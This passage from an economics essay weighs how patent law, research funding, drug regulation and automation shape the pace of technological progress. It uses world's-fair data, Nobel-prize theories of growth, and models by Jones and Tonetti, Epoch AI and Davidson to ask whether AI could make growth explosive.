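Comparisons between whole societies mix too many causes, so economists also look for places where a single rule differed. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, used the catalogues of the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876, which list nearly 33,000 exhibits, both patented and unpatented. Switzerland had no patent law at either date, Denmark had none in 1851, and the Netherlands had abolished its law in 1869.

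Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of invention, but strong evidence that they changed its direction. In 1851 a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents were scientific instruments, compared with a seventh of those from other countries. Instrument makers could keep their methods secret, while competitors could copy a new machine by taking it apart. Food processing also relied on secrecy, and its share of Dutch exhibits rose from 11% to 37% after the Netherlands abolished patents.

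*Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, a later review by Moser, reports that Switzerland, which had no patent law, sent 110 exhibits per million people to the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition, about three times the median country's 36. It also won more than four times the median number of prizes per person. Britain had a patent law, but its inventors had patented only 11% of their exhibits.

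Evidence from three small countries can't show that patents never matter. Switzerland had many skilled watchmakers, and its firms could copy inventions that foreigners had made in the hope of patenting them. But other evidence suggests that strong patent rights can slow invention. After American sewing-machine makers pooled their patents in 1856, sewing speeds improved more slowly until the pool dissolved in 1877. After the First World War, the US government let American firms use German chemical patents, and American invention in the affected technologies rose by 20%. Donges and Selgert (2021) found more world's fair exhibits from German territories after they adopted Prussia's patent law, which they credit to greater competition and the freer spread of knowledge. A patent law may therefore change the amount of invention as well as its direction.

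If AI makes thinking cheap, inventors will need less reward for it. But somebody will still have to pay for trials and factories, and a company may not do so if it expects rivals to copy the result. AI could also make products easier to copy, as better methods of chemical analysis did in the late nineteenth century by making secrets harder to keep. American inventors had patented none of the chemical inventions they exhibited at the 1851 world's fair, but about a fifth of those they exhibited in 1893.

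Rules for funding science matter too. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 who had standard grants from the National Institutes of Health and had won prizes early in their careers (MIT News, 2009). The Hughes institute funds scientists for five years at a time, urges them to take risks, and pays for two more years if it doesn't renew their funding. The standard grants last three to five years, have narrower aims and end at once if they aren't renewed.

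In an early draft, the Hughes investigators published three times as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the prizewinners did. The final version, from 2011, made the two groups more comparable and estimated that Hughes funding raised the number of such papers by 96% and the number of all papers by 39%. The Hughes investigators also had more flops, as one would expect of people who take more risks. Patience may explain only part of the difference, because the institute also gives its investigators more money and chooses them for their promise.

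If better funding rules doubled the effective effort of every researcher in the world, which is a generous assumption, the idea production function implies that technology would eventually be about 24% more advanced than otherwise, a gain of about 17 years. That would be an excellent result for an administrative change, but a doubling is small compared with the thousandfold increases in effort that AI forecasters expect.

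### Openness and replacement

The 2025 Nobel prize in economics was awarded for two larger theories of institutions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), Joel Mokyr received half for identifying what sustained technological growth requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products and firms replace old ones.

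Mokyr's central idea is "useful knowledge", which Scientific American explains as innovation based on scientific understanding. This understanding let people improve steam engines systematically and not just by trial and error, although the Cornish engines fit this explanation poorly because they improved before physicists had a full theory. People also need the freedom to apply what they know. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, argues that institutions have to give inventors incentives and means, and that these institutions work only if people share the beliefs behind them. In eighteenth-century Britain, the most important of these beliefs was a belief in progress.

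Mokyr doubts that formal rules alone started the Industrial Revolution. England passed its patent law in 1624 and its Bill of Rights in 1689, but the great wave of inventions began only in the 1760s. He gives more weight to how Parliament treated people who resisted new machines. Workers and established trades fought innovation almost everywhere in Europe, but the British government usually sided with the industrialists and sent troops when it thought that necessary.

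In Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, the historian David Wootton describes how Mokyr explains why this culture arose in Europe. The continent's many states competed, and its scholars shared their findings across borders in what they called the republic of letters. Wootton admires the argument but says it doesn't explain why no conqueror united Europe. He would give more credit to printing with an alphabet, which made it easier to learn to read and gave scholars everywhere identical texts to check. Both accounts are hard to test, because beliefs are hard to measure and there was only one first Industrial Revolution.

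Aghion and Howitt's theory, which they published in 1992, is easier to put into numbers. A firm that invents a better product earns profits until another firm replaces it. In simplified form,

value of an invention = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement).

Suppose an invention earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. If a rival has a 5% chance of replacing it each year, it is worth $100 million. If progress became ten times as fast and the chance rose to 50%, it would be worth only about $18 million. Faster progress therefore reduces the reward for each invention. AI would also reduce the cost of inventing, which might more than make up for the smaller reward in software, but perhaps not in medicine, where trials cost far more than thinking.

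The theory also explains why successful firms may come to obstruct technological progress. A firm with a leading product gains from competition until competition threatens that product, which gives the firm a reason to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Socialist planners deliberately kept newcomers out, and as a result Jánosi's floppy disk never succeeded commercially.

### Is population only one factor among many?

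If institutions matter this much, a model that explains progress by counting researchers may leave out the most important factor. Cowen made this objection to Charles Jones's work in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling it "far too much a one-factor model". He said the number of people in the world with real purchasing power had grown enormously, yet many fields had until recently become less innovative. Renaissance Florence produced its art with a population of about 60,000. Cowen thinks progress depends on the quality of the best people and institutions, and he wasn't sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably raise growth.

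The lack of acceleration is poor evidence against Jones's model, which he designed to explain it. In the version that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling the number of researchers raises technology growth from 1.25% to about 2.1% a year at first, and the effect then fades. Florence is a better example, but it shows that some places get far more from their people than others do, and having more people could also help. Cowen himself agreed that a world with a tenth of today's population could not have today's technology.

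Jones's defenders can also reply that institutions may change the level of technology without cancelling the effect of more thinkers. Suppose one of two worlds wastes nine tenths of its research effort. If effort grows ten-million-fold in both, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, technology advances about 33-fold in both, though the wasteful world remains behind.

This reply fails if the waste grows with the number of thinkers, for example because grant committees and journal editors can't cope with a millionfold increase in proposals and papers. It also fails if the obstacle is putting ideas to use, as in Cowen's best example. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable clean water, he says, though the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. A billion more engineers designing water systems would change little if nobody paid for the pipes or maintained them.

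Patel answered with the example of China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. Most of its growth came from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so it isn't evidence of how fast new technology could advance. It does show that bad institutions can keep a huge amount of known technology out of use, and that a change of policy can bring much of it into use within a generation.

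### Approving medicines

Medicines are the clearest current example of rules that delay the use of an invention. Cowen expects AI to cut the time it takes to develop some drugs from 20 years to 10, but each drug will still have to go through clinical trials and regulation at the end.

Some of the delay makes drugs safer. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around 1960. Few of them were American, because an official at the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the law passed. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, so the fall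 overstates what patients lost.

How soon a drug reaches patients depends on how long it needs to act in the body, how much evidence officials demand and how long they take to read the application. The reading time has been fairly easy to cut. A 1992 US law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the agency approved in that period and companies later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

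AI could reduce the reading time further. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, to help them summarise reports and compare documents. But even instant reading would save only about a year of a process that commonly takes more than ten years.

The amount of evidence regulators require is a harder issue because it depends on how much risk people will accept, but it can change under pressure. After protests by people with AIDS, the US Food and Drug Administration began in 1992 to approve some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as blood counts, before companies had shown that patients lived longer. If AI produced many drugs with large and obvious benefits, patients would have a much stronger case for similar changes.

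Looser rules also have drawbacks. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found too little evidence that the drug helped patients. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024. AI could help officials catch such mistakes sooner by tracking patients after approval, which might make earlier approval safer.

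AI could also help find out which rules work. Azoulay hopes to bring randomised trials to science policy. A funding agency could, for example, choose by lot which applicants get ten-year grants. AI could design the trial and analyse the results, but finding out whether the longer grants led to better research would take about ten years.

Even good evidence wouldn't settle the matter, because people often resist changes they understand. Cowen expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes daily life. He expects many opponents to be parents who trained their children for a different world, and doesn't expect most of them to fear catastrophe. AI can help reformers draft better laws and find compromises, but it can also help a company write objections to keep out a new competitor.

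## Whether the other inputs can be multiplied as well

AI and robots might one day build laboratories and factories and train technicians, as people do now. Those who argue that a shortage of these inputs holds back progress usually assume that their number is fixed, or nearly so. The pizzeria owner wouldn't have to crowd more cooks around one oven if machines could build more ovens. Progress could then be fast even if it depends on more than intelligence.

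### Automating ordinary work

In their article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they don't think research would be AI's most valuable use. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so there would be far more work outside research for an AI that could do any job.

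Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that machines and buildings can grow in line with the economy, while the number of workers can't. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. If the new machines include robots that can do the workers' jobs, output doubles, and the economy can use the extra output to build more robots.

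In such an economy,

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year.

With figures close to today's (a fifth of output reinvested, 40 cents of output a year per dollar of machines, and 5% of machines wearing out each year), a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year. Full automation therefore removes the limit that the workforce puts on growth, but growth becomes fast only if robots are cheap relative to what they produce or people reinvest much more. With half of output reinvested and 70 cents of output per dollar, the economy would grow by 30% a year, roughly the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Barnett think possible.

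A bigger economy could supply more of everything that technological progress needs, though more machines aren't progress in themselves. If the numbers of thinkers, laboratories and technicians all grew by 30% a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea production function implies that technology growth would eventually settle at 8% to 9% a year, about seven times the normal pace. Progress would speed up gradually, with about 22 years' worth of normal progress in the first decade and about 50 in the second.

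Firms would also gain production experience faster. Wartime labour hours per unit fell by 14% with each doubling of cumulative output. If costs fell at that rate, they would drop by about 0.6% a year when cumulative output grows by 3% a year, and by about 5.6% when it grows by 30%. At the 4% learning rate for the unit costs of military products, they would drop by only 0.2% and 1.5% a year.

Erdil and Barnett thus reject thinking as the main cause of progress but forecast faster growth than most economists. They expect AI to speed up science mostly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on, even after it can also do research. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), gives them some support. In these models, automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, and automating research would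 raise it further.

### Would AI take over research first?

If AI automated research long before other work, there would be years with plenty of thinkers and too few laboratories. Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely. They argue that a researcher has to manage long projects, work with other people and handle equipment, and that an AI able to do all this could already do most ordinary jobs.

There are good reasons to expect the opposite order, at least for the thinking part of research. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so an AI that is expensive to run would replace them before it replaced clerks. AI research also requires no licence. Failure does less harm in research than in surgery, where a bad incision can kill a patient, because a bad idea usually wastes only one experiment.

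Events in 2026 support this second view. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis while people still did most of the world's cooking, cleaning and building. But laboratory work hasn't advanced as quickly, so Erdil and Barnett may still be right about research as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on automated AI research as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but concludes that such research could radically accelerate AI progress.

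Another reply is that the gains from research spread well beyond whoever pays for it. The gains from AI research could spread especially widely, because ordinary work can't be automated until somebody develops the AI to do it. If AI researchers produced capable robots ten years sooner, the resulting boom would come from ordinary work, but it would start earlier because of thinking. Erdil and Barnett answer that AI will gain these abilities mainly from more computing infrastructure and only partly from cleverer research. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 counts against this, because METR attributed most of it to help from AI rather than to more computing for training.

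### An economy of weak links

Machines are unlikely to take over every job at once. Jones and Tonetti therefore model an economy in which they take over one task at a time, and in which every task is essential:

output = [sum over all tasks of (amount of the task done)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes the inner exponent about −2.3. A task that machines do in very large quantities then adds almost nothing to the sum, so the scarce tasks determine the total. But within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

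The value of 0.3 comes partly from studies of labour and capital, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity for tasks must be lower, because these studies also pick up firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also cite the share of income that American businesses pay for computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have kept shifting their spending towards them.

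Their best-known example is unlimited free software. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If nothing else changes,

output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%. In the same way, if one stage of a journey takes 2% of the travelling time, covering it instantly makes the whole journey only about 2% faster. The gain in output is about 0.9% with σ at 0.3, about 6% with σ at 0.75, and infinite with σ at 1.

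The same formula applies to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19%. But this assumes that the people who used to do that work do no other work instead. If they and their equipment could move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well, 1.5 times as much of each task would get done, and output would rise by about 78%. That estimate is too high, since some accountants would make poor electricians, but 19% is too low for an economy that has had time to adjust.

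Neither figure includes new inventions. The example shows how unlimited thinking would affect the production of existing goods, so it doesn't establish how fast technology would advance.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to work out how much automation has contributed to growth. They had an AI system from OpenAI list the essential tasks in American business and judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

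A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first and saves money only later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. Suppose a clerk and a machine both cost $1,000 for a certain job. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at their tasks. After 20 years at that rate, the machine would do the job for about half what the clerk would cost.

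Jones and Tonetti find that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if the machines they already used had improved just as much. For example, a better loom has limited value to a textile firm whose clerks still add up every invoice by hand.

These figures depend heavily on the AI system's judgements. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as the system estimated, their advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The share of growth that would have been lost without further automation also varies with σ, from 57% when σ is 0.1 to 134% when σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that TFP would have fallen.

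The 87% credited to better machines can overlap with research's share of growth, because somebody had to invent those machines. The accounting describes how new ideas raised productivity, and it credits an improvement to the machine whether the idea came from a laboratory, a mechanic or a factory's own experience.

### Two simulated futures

In the full model, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research. Because research uses goods of every kind, laboratories and equipment grow along with the economy.

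Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The paper is still preliminary. The table compares the version of 29 March 2026 with the newer figures in Charles Jones's slides of 1 May.

| Result | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue: income in 2060 compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
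| Past patterns continue: yearly growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Everything improves like computers: yearly growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Everything improves like computers: yearly growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Critics still quote the abstract of an earlier version, which put the gain in 2060 at 19%. In the March version, the computer-like economy reaches infinite income before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being a useful guide sometime before that date. The computer-like economy also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates assume that the acceleration has already started.

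Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. If past patterns continue, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years because there are still plenty of other tasks to automate.

Whether growth explodes also depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to machines to output and back to ideas. In the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if this strength is above 1. Approximately,

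strength of feedback = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%,

where the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical 1.7%, the strength is just under 1, and at the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about 2. The dividing line is 1.75%. No language model could judge seventy years of automation precisely enough to show which side of that line the American economy is on. Close to the line, though, growth accelerates so slowly that the difference hardly matters this century.

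### Is the assumed automation too slow?

The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts the model as an account of the past but objects that it contains little about AI. In the model, ideas improve all machines together, but real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them up. If a shortage of nurses became the last obstacle to growth, inventors would have an enormous incentive to build nursing robots. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so AI can't improve itself faster than the rest of the economy. And it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as quickly as companies invest in them.

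These are real omissions, and most of the omitted factors would make growth faster. But an incentive to automate nursing doesn't guarantee that anybody can do it soon. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which companies are still introducing more than 20 years after the US Defense Department's 2005 robot-car race.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that AI's ability to learn across tasks broke the old trend about a decade ago. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. On this view, robots mainly need ordinary engineering and more training, and AI will progress as rapidly on physical tasks as it has on computer tasks.

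That extension is the weakest step. A program can practise writing code millions of times a day, but a robot practising how to lift patients needs a body, time and someone to keep the patients safe. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still do work such as calming a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true only if machines can supply whatever becomes scarce next. If energy is the next shortage, a low elasticity holds back the economy as before, until people build more power stations.

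Even if everyone agreed on when capable robots will arrive, the disagreement might continue. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

### Feedback between industries

Unlike Jones and Tonetti, who model a single stock of ideas, Davidson and colleagues allow industries to advance at different speeds and help one another. Growth in their model becomes explosive if the feedback between technologies and the feedback from output to research spending are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

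For a single sector, a simplified version of this condition in the notation of the idea production function is

λ × f > β,

where f is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%, through both kinds of feedback. For the economy as a whole, λ is about a third of β, so a 1% improvement would have to raise research effort by more than 3%. For AI software, the two are roughly equal, so an increase of about 1% might be enough.

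Growth can explode when several sectors improve one another, even if no sector could grow explosively alone. In an invented example, a 10% improvement in software lets engineers make chips 5% better, and each 1% improvement in chips makes software 1.5% better. The original 10% improvement in software then leads to a further 7.5%, and the effect shrinks with each round. If each 1% improvement in chips instead made software 2.5% better, the further improvement would be 12.5%, and each round would be larger than the last. A modest change in one industry can therefore make growth explosive across the whole system.

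This may be why growth explodes within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, although AI does only 5% of the tasks outside software research. If software is already close to the dividing line, as the estimates of λ and β suggest, a small contribution from other sectors could move it across.

The six-year date is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple and base it on recent trends in AI, which may not continue. The result also depends on machines taking over the remaining tasks fast enough to keep bottlenecks from holding back growth, a condition that Jones and Tonetti and their critics disagree about. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could also delay the explosion. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours expects feedback outside software to transform society over five to 20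 years rather than in a few months.

### How fast each input could grow

The models treat "capital" or "tasks" as one thing, but the inputs to progress would expand at very different speeds. The estimates below are rough.

| Input | How fast it could grow | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About twofold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario | Chip factories and electricity |
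| Robots and laboratories | Perhaps twofold a year once robots help to build them | Factories, materials and energy |
| Production experience | As fast as cumulative output | Customers, and the shrinking gain from each further unit |
| Biological and chemical waiting time | More experiments can run side by side, but each still takes time | The speed of cells, bodies and reactions |
| Law and public consent | No natural rate; a law can change in a week or stay for decades | Disagreement about risks and who gains |

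Computing power would probably grow fastest at first, because the industry already exists and is expanding. Robots start from a much lower base. Factories install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most of which do only a few jobs. Even if companies switched to robots that could do anything a person can, and doubled production every year, it would take about 13 years to build one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. A robot that worked round the clock might replace four people, but that would shorten the wait by only two years.

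Laboratories depend on the same factories and builders, so they would probably multiply at a similar pace. Extra laboratories would help most in fields where thousands of experiments can run at once. Trammell notes that better tools, including better robots, might also make redesigning and rebuilding a factory much faster. Some delays that seem fixed are therefore caused by a shortage of equipment.

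Energy and land would matter later. Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy about 14 times as large, and its energy use would rise nearly as much unless production became more efficient. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources. AI can help people find substitutes for scarce materials, but a mine or a power station still takes time to build.

Waiting time would probably be the last physical limit to remain, because machines can make every other input in the table or gain it by making things. Only two trials that each follow patients for five years can run one after the other in a decade, however many hospitals there are. Reliable early signs of whether a drug works could shorten many of these trials. Waiting time matters much more for medicine than for batteries or software, where engineers can learn most of what they need in days or months.

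In fields without long biological waits, law and public consent are the limits most likely to outlast the others. They could also be the first to slow progress, since a government can refuse permission for the factories and power stations that everything else depends on. Erdil and Barnett expect machines to displace workers on a large scale before AI brings dramatic advances in medicine or technology. If they are right, voters will have to decide whether to allow more robots when many of them have lost their jobs and few have benefited from new treatments.
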